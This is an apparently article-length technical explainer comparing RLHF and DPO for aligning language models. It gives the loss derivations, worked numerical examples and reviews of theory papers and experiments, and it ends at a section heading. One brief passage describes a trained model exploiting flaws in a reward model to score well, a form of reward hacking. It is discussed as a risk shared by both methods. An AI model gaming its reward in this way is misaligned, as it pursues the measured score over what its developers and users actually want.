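# DPO and RLHF for General Alignment: What Is Known Beyond Format and Tone

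## How RLHF and DPO work, and what lies beyond format and tone

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) are two methods for training a language model on judgments about which of its answers are better. Developers apply them after pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A pretrained model can write fluently and still ignore instructions, invent facts or produce abusive text, because it was trained to predict words rather than to help users safely.

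With RLHF, developers train a separate network to score answers and then train the language model to earn high scores. With DPO, they skip the scoring network and train the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. DPO is simpler and takes less compute, and it has a reputation as a tool for adjusting tone and style. It is less clear whether DPO also matches RLHF on general alignment, which means getting a model to behave as intended across safety, truthfulness, values and useful substance, including on inputs unlike its training data.

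### The RLHF pipeline

InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is a well-documented early example of RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built it. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts.

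Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which consist of a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, so ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that starts from an SFT model and outputs a single number for any prompt and answer.

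The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects those numbers to human choices:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers score 2 and 1, the formula predicts that a labeler will prefer the higher-scoring one with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change this probability, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. To train the reward model, developers minimize the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.

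The labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers outside their training data with 69.6% accuracy. DPO has the same problem because it learns from the same kind of preference pair.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the model's probabilities towards answers that scored well. This stage needs prompts but no further human labels, and Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 unlabelled prompts for it. The objective is

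$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The expectation is the average reward of the model's own answers. The KL penalty grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets its price. A reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble the ones it learned from. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards strange answers that score well and that no labeler would like, or collapse into repeating a single high-scoring answer. For InstructGPT, the team also mixed in updates on ordinary pretraining text, because RLHF alone had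 lowered the model's scores on several public tests, reading comprehension and translation among them.

### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from that same objective and show that, under certain assumptions, training can reach its optimum with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. For one preference pair, the loss is

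$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big), \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

and training minimizes its average over the dataset. The term $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole preferred answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ is the probability that the frozen reference model gives to it. The logarithm of their ratio is $\Delta_w$, which is positive if the model has become more likely to write that answer and negative if it has become less likely. For the rejected answer, the log-ratio is $\Delta_l$. Multiplied by $\beta$, an answer's log-ratio is its implicit reward, the score that a DPO model assigns to it. The DPO loss is then the reward-model loss from RLHF with the implicit reward in the place of $r$.

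Take one pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over all its tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes), so large negative values are normal. The figures here are invented:

| | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, model in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −40 | −38 | +2 |
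| Rejected answer | −35 | −38 | −3 |

The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3. Their difference is 0.5, so $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62 and the loss is about 0.47. Before training, the two models are identical, so the difference is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training has therefore reduced the loss on this pair, even though the reference model favoured the rejected answer, because the loss depends only on changes from the reference model's log-probabilities.

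Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(-0.5)$, about 0.38, for this pair. A pair whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order gets a weight above 0.5, and a pair with a wide correct margin gets a weight near zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they removed the weighting. At $\beta = 0.5$, which they used for summarization, the same movement would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.08. With a larger $\beta$, the loss approaches zero after a smaller departure from the reference model, so the trained model stays closer to it.

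Nathan Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course that the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If both answers had ended at −42, the changes would be −2 and −7, the margin would again be 0.5, and the loss would be identical, even though the model had become less likely to write the preferred answer. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, and the loss does not determine which ones.

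### Reward, data source and type of feedback

Researchers who compare PPO with DPO usually change both the form of the reward and the source of the training answers, but they often report these two separate changes as one.

RLHF uses an explicit reward model, which is a separate network, while DPO uses an implicit reward defined by the trained model's own probabilities. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that reward modelling does not disappear completely under DPO, since the log-ratio takes over that role. In practice, an explicit reward model can grade new answers to prompts that nobody has labelled, whereas standard DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset.

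On-policy data are answers sampled from the model during training, and off-policy data come from elsewhere or from an earlier version of the model. PPO trains on on-policy answers, while standard DPO trains on a fixed set. How closely that set matches what the model would produce varies widely. In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the pairs come from the reference model, so they are on-policy at the first step and become less so as training changes the model. In their own experiments, however, the summarization preferences compared answers from a different SFT model, and the dialogue pairs came from a language model they could not identify.

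RLHF is also partly off-policy. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model were between answers from SFT models, so the reward model learned mostly from older answers than the ones it later scored.

The DPO loss can also be used with newly generated answers. In online DPO, a developer samples answers from the current model, labels them with a reward model or another judge, and applies the same loss. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compared offline, semi-online and fully online DPO. Fully online DPO performed about as well as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and both did significantly better than offline DPO. Semi-online DPO, which updates the answer-generating model less often, came close to the fully online results. Using newer answers with the same loss closed most of the gap between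 offline DPO and GRPO, so a finding that PPO beat offline DPO does not by itself show that an explicit reward model helped.

Many recent "DPO versus RL" results introduce another difference because they use reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as a test case for a program or a known answer to a maths problem. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if a verifier accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO, which is often used for this training, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every answer gets zero and the model learns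 nothing from the prompt.

That calculation uses no human preferences, which is why *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) separates such training from PPO and DPO on preference pairs. Verifiable rewards can still be combined with DPO, since a developer can use a checker to decide which of two answers counts as preferred. But a ranking of methods on maths problems should not be applied to honesty or safety, where there is rarely a checker. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* gives some reason for caution, since training on only verifiable or only non-verifiable tasks brought limited benefits, or even losses, on the other kind.

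### Sorting the outcomes

Format and tone cover how a model presents an answer: its length, layout, politeness and voice. Everything that concerns what the answer asserts, does or refuses lies beyond them. Ouyang and colleagues sorted this larger territory with a scheme from earlier work, in which an aligned model is helpful, honest and harmless, and they gave labelers a checklist of specific faults to mark. A somewhat finer division suits the comparison of RLHF and DPO:

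| Outcome | What it covers | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Format and tone | Length, layout, politeness, voice | A judge model scores friendliness |
| Useful substance | Whether the answer does the task and respects its constraints | Labelers mark failures to follow the instruction |
| Safety | Whether the model avoids harmful content and actions | Labelers mark harmful advice or encouragement of violence |
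| Truthfulness | Whether the claims in the answer are true | Labelers count invented facts in summaries of a given text |
| Values | Which moral and political judgments the model expresses, and whose preferences they reflect | Researchers compare its answers with the views of different groups |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Whether the other outcomes hold on prompts unlike the training data | Researchers test a model in languages that its preference data barely contained |

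The InstructGPT results show why a single score is not enough. In 2022, labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but that win rate doesn't show how much each behavior improved. On tasks where the answer should rely only on a supplied text, InstructGPT models invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Toxic output fell by only about a quarter, and only when the prompt asked the model to be respectful. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement.

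Some of the outcomes also conflict. When a user asks for something harmful, a more helpful answer is a less safe one. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A model trained on that data would learn to put helpfulness first under either RLHF or DPO, so it would be a mistake to attribute that priority to the algorithm. A model's values can be misattributed too. The team acknowledged that it had aligned GPT-3 to the preferences of a particular group, mostly its labelers and researchers, and not to "human values" more broadly.

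A single preference pair can mix several of these outcomes. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, a guide for customers who fine-tune its models, gives an example in which a user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred answer describes morning clouds and later sunshine, with a high near 68°F and a low around 57°F. The rejected answer is only that it is not particularly cold. The preferred answer is longer, which is a matter of format, and more informative, which is a matter of useful substance. It also involves truthfulness, because it makes specific claims that could be false.

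In this example, the conversation contains only the user's question and the list of available tools is empty, so nothing in the input supplies a forecast. A model could lower its loss on this pair by writing longer answers, by reporting the figures that people want, or by making figures up. The DPO loss does not distinguish between these behaviors, because it contains only the probabilities of two complete texts. Training a reward model on the pair would leave the same ambiguity. Which behavior a model learns depends on the rest of the data and perhaps on the method, so RLHF and DPO could produce different behavior from the same data.

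The example in a Microsoft developer blog post (2026) looks cleaner but has the same flaw. The prompt asks for the capital of France. The preferred answer is Paris, and the rejected one is London, preceded by "I think". Because the rejected answer is both wrong and hedged, a model could learn from this pair either to be right or to sound sure.

### Where DPO's reputation comes from

In its guide, OpenAI recommends DPO for chat messages with the right tone and style and for summaries that focus on the right things. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) also recommends it for tone and politeness, and warns against using it to teach completely new tasks. But the same document also lists code quality and compliance with legal, ethical and safety standards among the applications where DPO is particularly effective.

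The demonstration that follows covers only tone. OpenAI generated 500 pairs for a fictional company, each with an exuberant customer-service reply and a curt one, and used 400 of them to train GPT-4.1 mini. A judge model then scored replies from 0 to 4 for warmth and energy. A correct, businesslike reply with little warmth earns a 1. This evaluation could not detect an effect on truthfulness or safety.

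OpenAI's advice is meant for customers who start from a finished model and want to adjust it. Their alternatives to DPO are SFT and reinforcement fine-tuning, which OpenAI recommends for tasks with measurable feedback. That leaves DPO for cases where no answer is objectively correct, such as tone. This division makes sense for a product range, but it is little evidence of what DPO could do in place of RLHF when a developer first aligns a model. OpenAI handles safety on the platform separately, by testing each fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harm and blocking the ones that fail. The advice will also soon be out of date, since OpenAI has closed the fine-tuning platform to new users and will let eligible existing customers start training jobs only until January 6, 2027.

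Microsoft makes a much broader claim in *Direct preference optimization (preview)*, a page for Azure customers that describes DPO as lighter and faster than RLHF and "equally effective at alignment", though it too singles out tone, style and content preferences as the best uses. Microsoft's 2026 blog post adds accuracy and the reduction of harmful output to the list. All of these pages advise customers, and none reports a comparison with RLHF, so neither OpenAI's narrow recommendation nor Microsoft's broader one is evidence of whether DPO can improve more than style.

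The original DPO paper made a similar claim of parity. Rafailov and colleagues concluded that DPO aligns models with human preferences "as well as or better than existing methods". They tested it in 2023 on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

For the sentiment task, GPT-2-large continued the opening words of film reviews, and a classifier rewarded positive continuations. DPO achieved more reward than PPO for a given departure from the reference model, even when PPO had direct access to the classifier. For summarization, GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, condensed Reddit posts. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, and human raters chose DPO over PPO in 58% of direct comparisons. Under a simple instruction, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the team told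 it to value concision.

The dialogue task comes closest to general alignment because it used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset of 170,000 conversations. But the judge was asked only which response was more helpful. The task also had no working PPO baseline, because the team could not get an existing PPO model to beat the untuned base model. They instead used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough proxy for what PPO could achieve. None of the three tasks had a separate score for safety or truthfulness.

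Rafailov and colleagues ran one test on unfamiliar inputs, using models trained on Reddit posts to summarize news articles. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, and PPO's did so 26% of the time. This was a mild change, since the task was the same and only the kind of text differed. The researchers called the result initial evidence and asked for more comprehensive study. Later work has been less favourable to DPO. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) says that explicit reward models generalize better and that DPO performs poorly on prompts that differ from its training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes the more measured claim that PPO can match or beat DPO on difficult alignment tasks when developers tune it carefully and sample on-policy.

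DPO spread anyway, mostly because people could get it to run. Lambert recalls that it appeared when many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and that most open models described as aligned at the time had received only SFT. Developers didn't find data and settings that worked until about autumn 2023. The open models Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made the method popular. He now thinks that DPO produces a good model but not the best one, and that the base model and the data matter far more than the choice of algorithm variant.

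## Theory: when the two methods should produce the same model

The claim that DPO can replace RLHF began with a mathematical derivation, which is correct. But the derivation describes ideal training, and real DPO and RLHF runs will produce the same model only if several conditions hold. Theorists have since argued about which of those conditions fail in practice and which method does worse when they fail.

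### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Take one prompt $x$ and suppose that the reward $r$ is known. The first step is to find the model that maximizes the RLHF objective, which is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective for the prompt equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every model, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best model. The ideal result of RLHF is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, its odds against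 that answer are $e^2$, or about 7.4, times what they were under the reference model.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because there are far too many possible answers to sum over. The second step is to solve the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The third step is to put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on reward differences. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

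$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The probability of a human choice now depends only on the optimal model $\pi^*$ and the reference model. The fourth step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model being trained, $\pi_\theta$, and adjusts its parameters to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

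The derivation works for any reward, whether labelers were rewarding politeness or honesty, so DPO's reputation as a tool for tone has no basis in it. For the fourth step to return the RLHF optimum, however, five things have to hold:

- Human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with one reward behind them all.
- There are enough labels to pin down how often people prefer each answer.
- The compared answers cover the answers that a trained model might write.
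- The networks can represent the functions they are supposed to learn.
- Training actually finds the optimum, by minimizing the DPO loss in one case and by maximizing the reward objective in the other.

The Bradley-Terry condition is certainly false to some degree. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference-learning methods, lists two ways it fails. People's preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A) because different qualities decide different comparisons. Labelers also disagree with one another, and pairwise comparisons cannot reveal how many kinds of labeler there are or what each kind wants. These failures matter a great deal for values, but they give little reason to choose one method over the other, since both fit the same formula to the same pairs.

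DPO and RLHF's reward model are also equally vulnerable to having too few labels. If a dataset contains only one label for a pair, the loss keeps falling as the reward difference grows, so no finite difference is best. In RLHF, the KL penalty can limit the damage because it applies throughout the reinforcement learning stage. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the ideal solution and does not restrain the model as it trains toward that solution, which may be why DPO overfits more easily.

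### Answers that no labeler compared

The best-known theoretical argument against DPO comes from the coverage condition. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves that every model RLHF could produce from a preference dataset also minimizes the DPO loss on that dataset, but that RLHF could never produce some of the models that minimize this loss.

The first half implies that if PPO finds a model that scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward model, that model is also a solution for DPO. Dropping the reward model therefore does not remove the danger of such exploitation.

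The second half relies on an example with three possible answers, A, B and C, and a dataset with only one pair, in which A is preferred to B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A model that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The RLHF result | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the trained model gives A and B the probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which is zero when $b$ is zero, for any positive $a$. C does not appear in the formula, so the model can put 90% of its probability on C and still have zero loss. Under RLHF, the optimal probability of each response is proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, so C, whose reference probability is zero, stays at zero for any finite reward. For general alignment, C could be a false or harmful answer that no labeler saw.

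Real language models compute each token's probability with a function that never returns exactly zero, so every possible answer has some probability under the reference model. Suppose C's reference probability is one in a million. With $\beta = 0.1$, the RLHF optimum makes C nine times as likely as A if C's reward is higher than A's by $0.1 \times \log(4.5 \times 10^6)$, about 1.5. A reward model trained only on A and B could easily make an error of that size.

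The objection to the theorem as stated is correct. Any DPO solution that gives every answer some probability has an implicit reward, and if RLHF uses that reward as its reward model, its exact optimum is the same model as the DPO solution. The second half of the theorem therefore shows no difference between the two methods when the reference model gives every answer some probability and the reward model can take any form.

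The remaining point concerns which solution training is likely to reach. During PPO the model sometimes writes answers like C, and the KL penalty then reduces the reward according to how far the model has departed from the reference model. Standard DPO has no such step, so C's probability depends on the side effects of the updates to A and B. Xu and colleagues simulated this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23, so the effect doesn't require a starting probability of exactly zero. The reward model also overrated some answers outside the data, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them. A simulation this small cannot show how often the effect occurs in a language model, though PPO also beat DPO in the team's dialogue and code experiments.

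### How much the data must cover

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) considered the three-answer example too easy. It requires people to always prefer A, which implies an infinite difference in reward under the Bradley-Terry model, and it lets DPO's implicit reward be wrong by any amount. They built a version in which the implicit reward is almost right.

Suppose the reference model writes only A and B, and their probabilities under the RLHF optimum add up to 1. Suppose also that the rewards DPO learns for A and B are each only 0.01 too low. With $\beta = 0.1$, each answer then gets $e^{-0.1}$, or about 90.5%, of its optimal probability, and the remaining 9.5% goes to C. Because the reference model gives C zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the RLHF objective is minus infinity.

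Song and colleagues generalize this by proving that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee anything about the RLHF objective. Global coverage means that, for some constant $C$, no possible model gives any answer more than $C$ times its probability under the reference model. When it holds, DPO falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the implicit reward on the reference model's answers.

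RLHF needs a weaker condition than DPO. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the KL divergence of the exact RLHF solution from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$, so the constant only has to cover models within that distance. This local constant is never larger than the global one, so the guarantee for RLHF is never worse than the one for DPO and can be much better.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same way if the reward model could give C an unlimited score. Developers normally clip or normalize reward scores, so this doesn't happen in practice. DPO has no equally natural place to clip or normalize, because its implicit reward is a ratio of probabilities. So some of RLHF's theoretical advantage comes from routine engineering practice rather than from its objective.

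The theorem's guarantee for DPO is also weaker for long answers than it first appears. An answer with a log-probability of −40 under the reference model, like the preferred answer in the earlier worked example, has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. A model that always wrote that answer would give it more than $10^{17}$ times its reference probability, so the global constant is at least that large. With a constant of that size, the guarantee is useless unless the implicit reward is impossibly accurate.

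RLHF's guarantee is hardly more useful in this case. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit on the KL divergence is 20. A model that writes the unlikely answer half the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, has a divergence of about 19.3. This is within the limit, so the local constant is also above $10^{17}$. Song and colleagues note that the local constant can grow exponentially. The practical result of their work is the limit on KL divergence, which exact RLHF satisfies and DPO may not.

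They tested that idea with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and also samples fresh answers from the current model to apply a KL penalty. It needs no reward model and no new labels. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, the KL divergence fell from 69 under DPO to 49 under HyPO, and the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44% to 50.5%. This win rate was still below published results for PPO.

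HyPO also beat DPO on two tests of chat quality with Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO. On MT-Bench it averaged 8.09, against 7.75 for DPO, but this only matched the model's score before training. The two methods hardly differed in truthfulness and knowledge. HyPO scored 45.6 and DPO 45.0 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Across five tests of knowledge and reasoning, including TruthfulQA, HyPO averaged 65.5 and DPO 65.3. The team trained only the last four layers of the network, which may have limited any effect, but the experiment gives no sign that better control of the KL divergence makes a model noticeably more truthful.

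### When the networks cannot represent the ideal solution

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines the limits of the networks rather than data coverage. It assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, but allows the networks to be misspecified, meaning that no setting of a network's parameters gives the right function. It compares the methods by the trained model's true reward minus the KL penalty.

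| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Language model can represent the RLHF optimum | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO does at least as well |
| Language model cannot | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

The top-right case is the simplest. RLHF goes wrong because it optimizes against a bad reward model, while DPO skips the reward-modeling stage and can still reach the right model.

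In the bottom-left case, no available model is ideal, and the two methods can pick different imperfect ones. RLHF picks the model that earns the most reward after the penalty. DPO picks the model whose implicit reward best predicts which answers people chose, which may not be the one that earns the most reward. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which RLHF is strictly better, and in which online DPO does no better than offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its loss close to the RLHF objective. Fresh data therefore can't always make up for what DPO loses by skipping the reward model.

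When neither the policy nor the reward model can represent its ideal function, the better method depends on which of the two is further off. If the reward model and DPO's implicit reward can represent exactly the same set of functions, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well because they make the same error. Online DPO can beat both in some of these cases because its comparisons come from the current model. No method is best in all four cases.

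Shi and colleagues nevertheless think real systems are more likely to favour RLHF, because the ideal language model is harder to learn than a reward model with a network of the same size. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, while a language model chooses one token at a time. At every token, the ideal language model must therefore account for the rewards of all possible continuations, weighted by how likely the reference model is to write them. This difference would also help explain how OpenAI could train the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with a reward model of only 6 billion parameters.

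The same argument implies that DPO can need more data than a reward model. Suppose an answer has $d$ measurable features and people care about only $k$ of them. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, and with $n$ comparisons its squared error shrinks roughly as $k \log d / n$. DPO's implicit reward must also include the value of future tokens, which can depend on all $d$ features even when the reward doesn't, so its error shrinks only as $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, $k \log d$ is about 69, compared with 1,000 for DPO.

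That contrast probably overstates RLHF's advantage. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. At 5% of 1,000 features, $k \log d$ is about 345, so the advantage falls to a factor of about three, ignoring constants that could change it in either direction. The proof covers an artificial task with two-token answers and relies on an estimator that restricts the reward to a few features, which ordinary reward-model training does not do. The paper offers a version that is easier to compute, but its error bound is no smaller than DPO's in the range where the lower limit on DPO's error applies. The theorem gives a plausible reason why a reward model might learn more from the same labels, but it does not show that reward models trained in the usual way do.

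The team's small-scale experiments agree with the theory. They used GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, and treated an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward, so they measured something closer to safety than to tone. RLHF beat online DPO when the team froze half of the language model's layers and gave RLHF the true scorer. When they instead froze no layers and weakened the reward model, online DPO did better. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, a reward model's advantage over DPO's implicit reward grew as the number of pairs fell.

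They also reinterpret older results, though one reinterpretation is less convincing. They attribute DPO's win over PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' film-review experiment to a weak reward model. But DPO also beat the version of PPO that had direct access to the classifier, which a weak reward model cannot explain. PPO more likely failed to reach its own optimum. Reaching it is the last of the five conditions, and neither the coverage results nor the misspecification results address it.

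### When the reference model favours the rejected answer

Yet another challenge concerns the starting model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the two methods optimize equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF optimum gives every preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Since RLHF multiplies the reference odds by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two true rewards, their condition is

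$$\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

It fails when the reference model favours the rejected answer so strongly that the reward cannot overcome the KL penalty.

For example, suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.01 and the rejected answer 0.60, and 55% of people choose the preferred one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that 55% corresponds to a reward difference of $\log(0.55/0.45)$, about 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, exact RLHF multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by about 7.4, raising them from 1/60 to about 0.12. The rejected answer is still about eight times as likely as the preferred one, so the condition fails.

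Now train DPO on the same pair, with a large number of labels of which 55% go one way and 45% the other. If $m$ is the difference between the two implicit rewards, the average loss is

$$-0.55 \log \sigma(m) - 0.45 \log \sigma(-m)$$

This loss is smallest when $\sigma(m) = 0.55$, which again gives $m \approx 0.2$ and final odds of 0.12. The loss there is 0.688, down from 0.6931 before training. To make the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one, $m$ would have to exceed 0.41, where the loss is 0.6935, slightly higher than before training. Ideal DPO and exact RLHF therefore reach the same solution even though the condition fails, so "only if" is wrong.

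Yang and colleagues concede part of this in an appendix, where they say that the substitution in DPO's derivation is valid whichever answer the optimum favours. They argue that the two objectives differ after that step because the DPO loss always falls as $m$ rises, which pushes the model without limit towards the preferred answer. This is true only if every label marks the same answer as preferred. In that case, a reward model trained on those labels also learns an unlimited reward difference, so RLHF pushes the model towards the same answer without limit too.

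The gap appears in their proof that the methods differ when the condition fails. They move the RLHF optimum slightly towards the preferred answer and calculate that the DPO loss goes down. The calculation leaves out the labels that favour the other answer and never uses the assumption that the condition has failed. The same steps would therefore "prove" that the methods differ even when the condition holds, which contradicts the other half of the theorem.

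In another appendix, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can also end up favouring the rejected answer. In RLHF, they argue, this outcome is explicitly the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty, and developers can diagnose the problem and then adjust $\beta$ or improve the reward model. With DPO, they argue, developers can't see the problem because the loss curve looks healthy.

This is a reasonable warning about monitoring, but it does little to distinguish the methods. Both use the same $\beta$, and lowering it to 0.04 in the worked case would make the preferred answer about 2.5 times as likely as the other under either method. The problem is also easy to detect in DPO, because training already computes the log-probabilities of both answers, so a developer can count the pairs that remain in the wrong order. An average reward score in RLHF would not reveal that order either.

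The worked case shows a weakness that DPO and RLHF share, if it is a weakness at all. A 55% preference is weak evidence, and the KL penalty exists to stop weak evidence from overturning the reference model. Had 61% of people chosen the preferred answer, the trained model would have favored it over the rejected one. The result is still worrying for safety. If the rejected answer is harmful, and all the remaining answers earn the same reward as the rejected one, the trained model will write the harmful answer about 56% of the time, compared with 60% before training. A lower $\beta$, clearer labels or a better starting model would help, but switching from DPO to RLHF would not.

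It is harder to say how common such cases are. Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of the pairs in a widely used dataset violated their condition with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and $\beta = 0.1$. But the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities had a standard deviation of about 47, while the average correction from the reward was only 0.2, so the count mostly reflects which answer had the higher probability under the reference model. Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because they contain more tokens, so some of the violations may occur only because the preferred answer is longer than the rejected one.

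Large gaps can make training difficult, however. In the worked case, DPO's weight on the pair would fall only from 0.5 to 0.4 by the time the two answers became equally likely. If the reference model favoured the rejected answer by 47 in log-probability, the weight would be below 0.01 by that point, and further progress would be very slow.

To test the effect of a bad starting model, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then ran DPO on the rest. DPO's length-adjusted win rates on a chat benchmark were 15% to 17%. Their method, constrained preference optimization, requires a larger margin for each pair and scored 24% to 28%. Because it changes the objective, its higher scores are not evidence about whether the original DPO objective is equivalent to RLHF. The researchers did not run RLHF from the same damaged models,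 but the worked case suggests that it would also have done poorly.

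## Head-to-head experiments on the same preference data

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether these theoretical differences matter by comparing DPO and PPO when both start from the same model and train on the same preference pairs. Across five datasets and 11 benchmarks, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. But the size and even the direction of the difference depended on the dataset and on what the benchmark measured, so the average is a poor guide to general alignment.

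### Five datasets and one starting model

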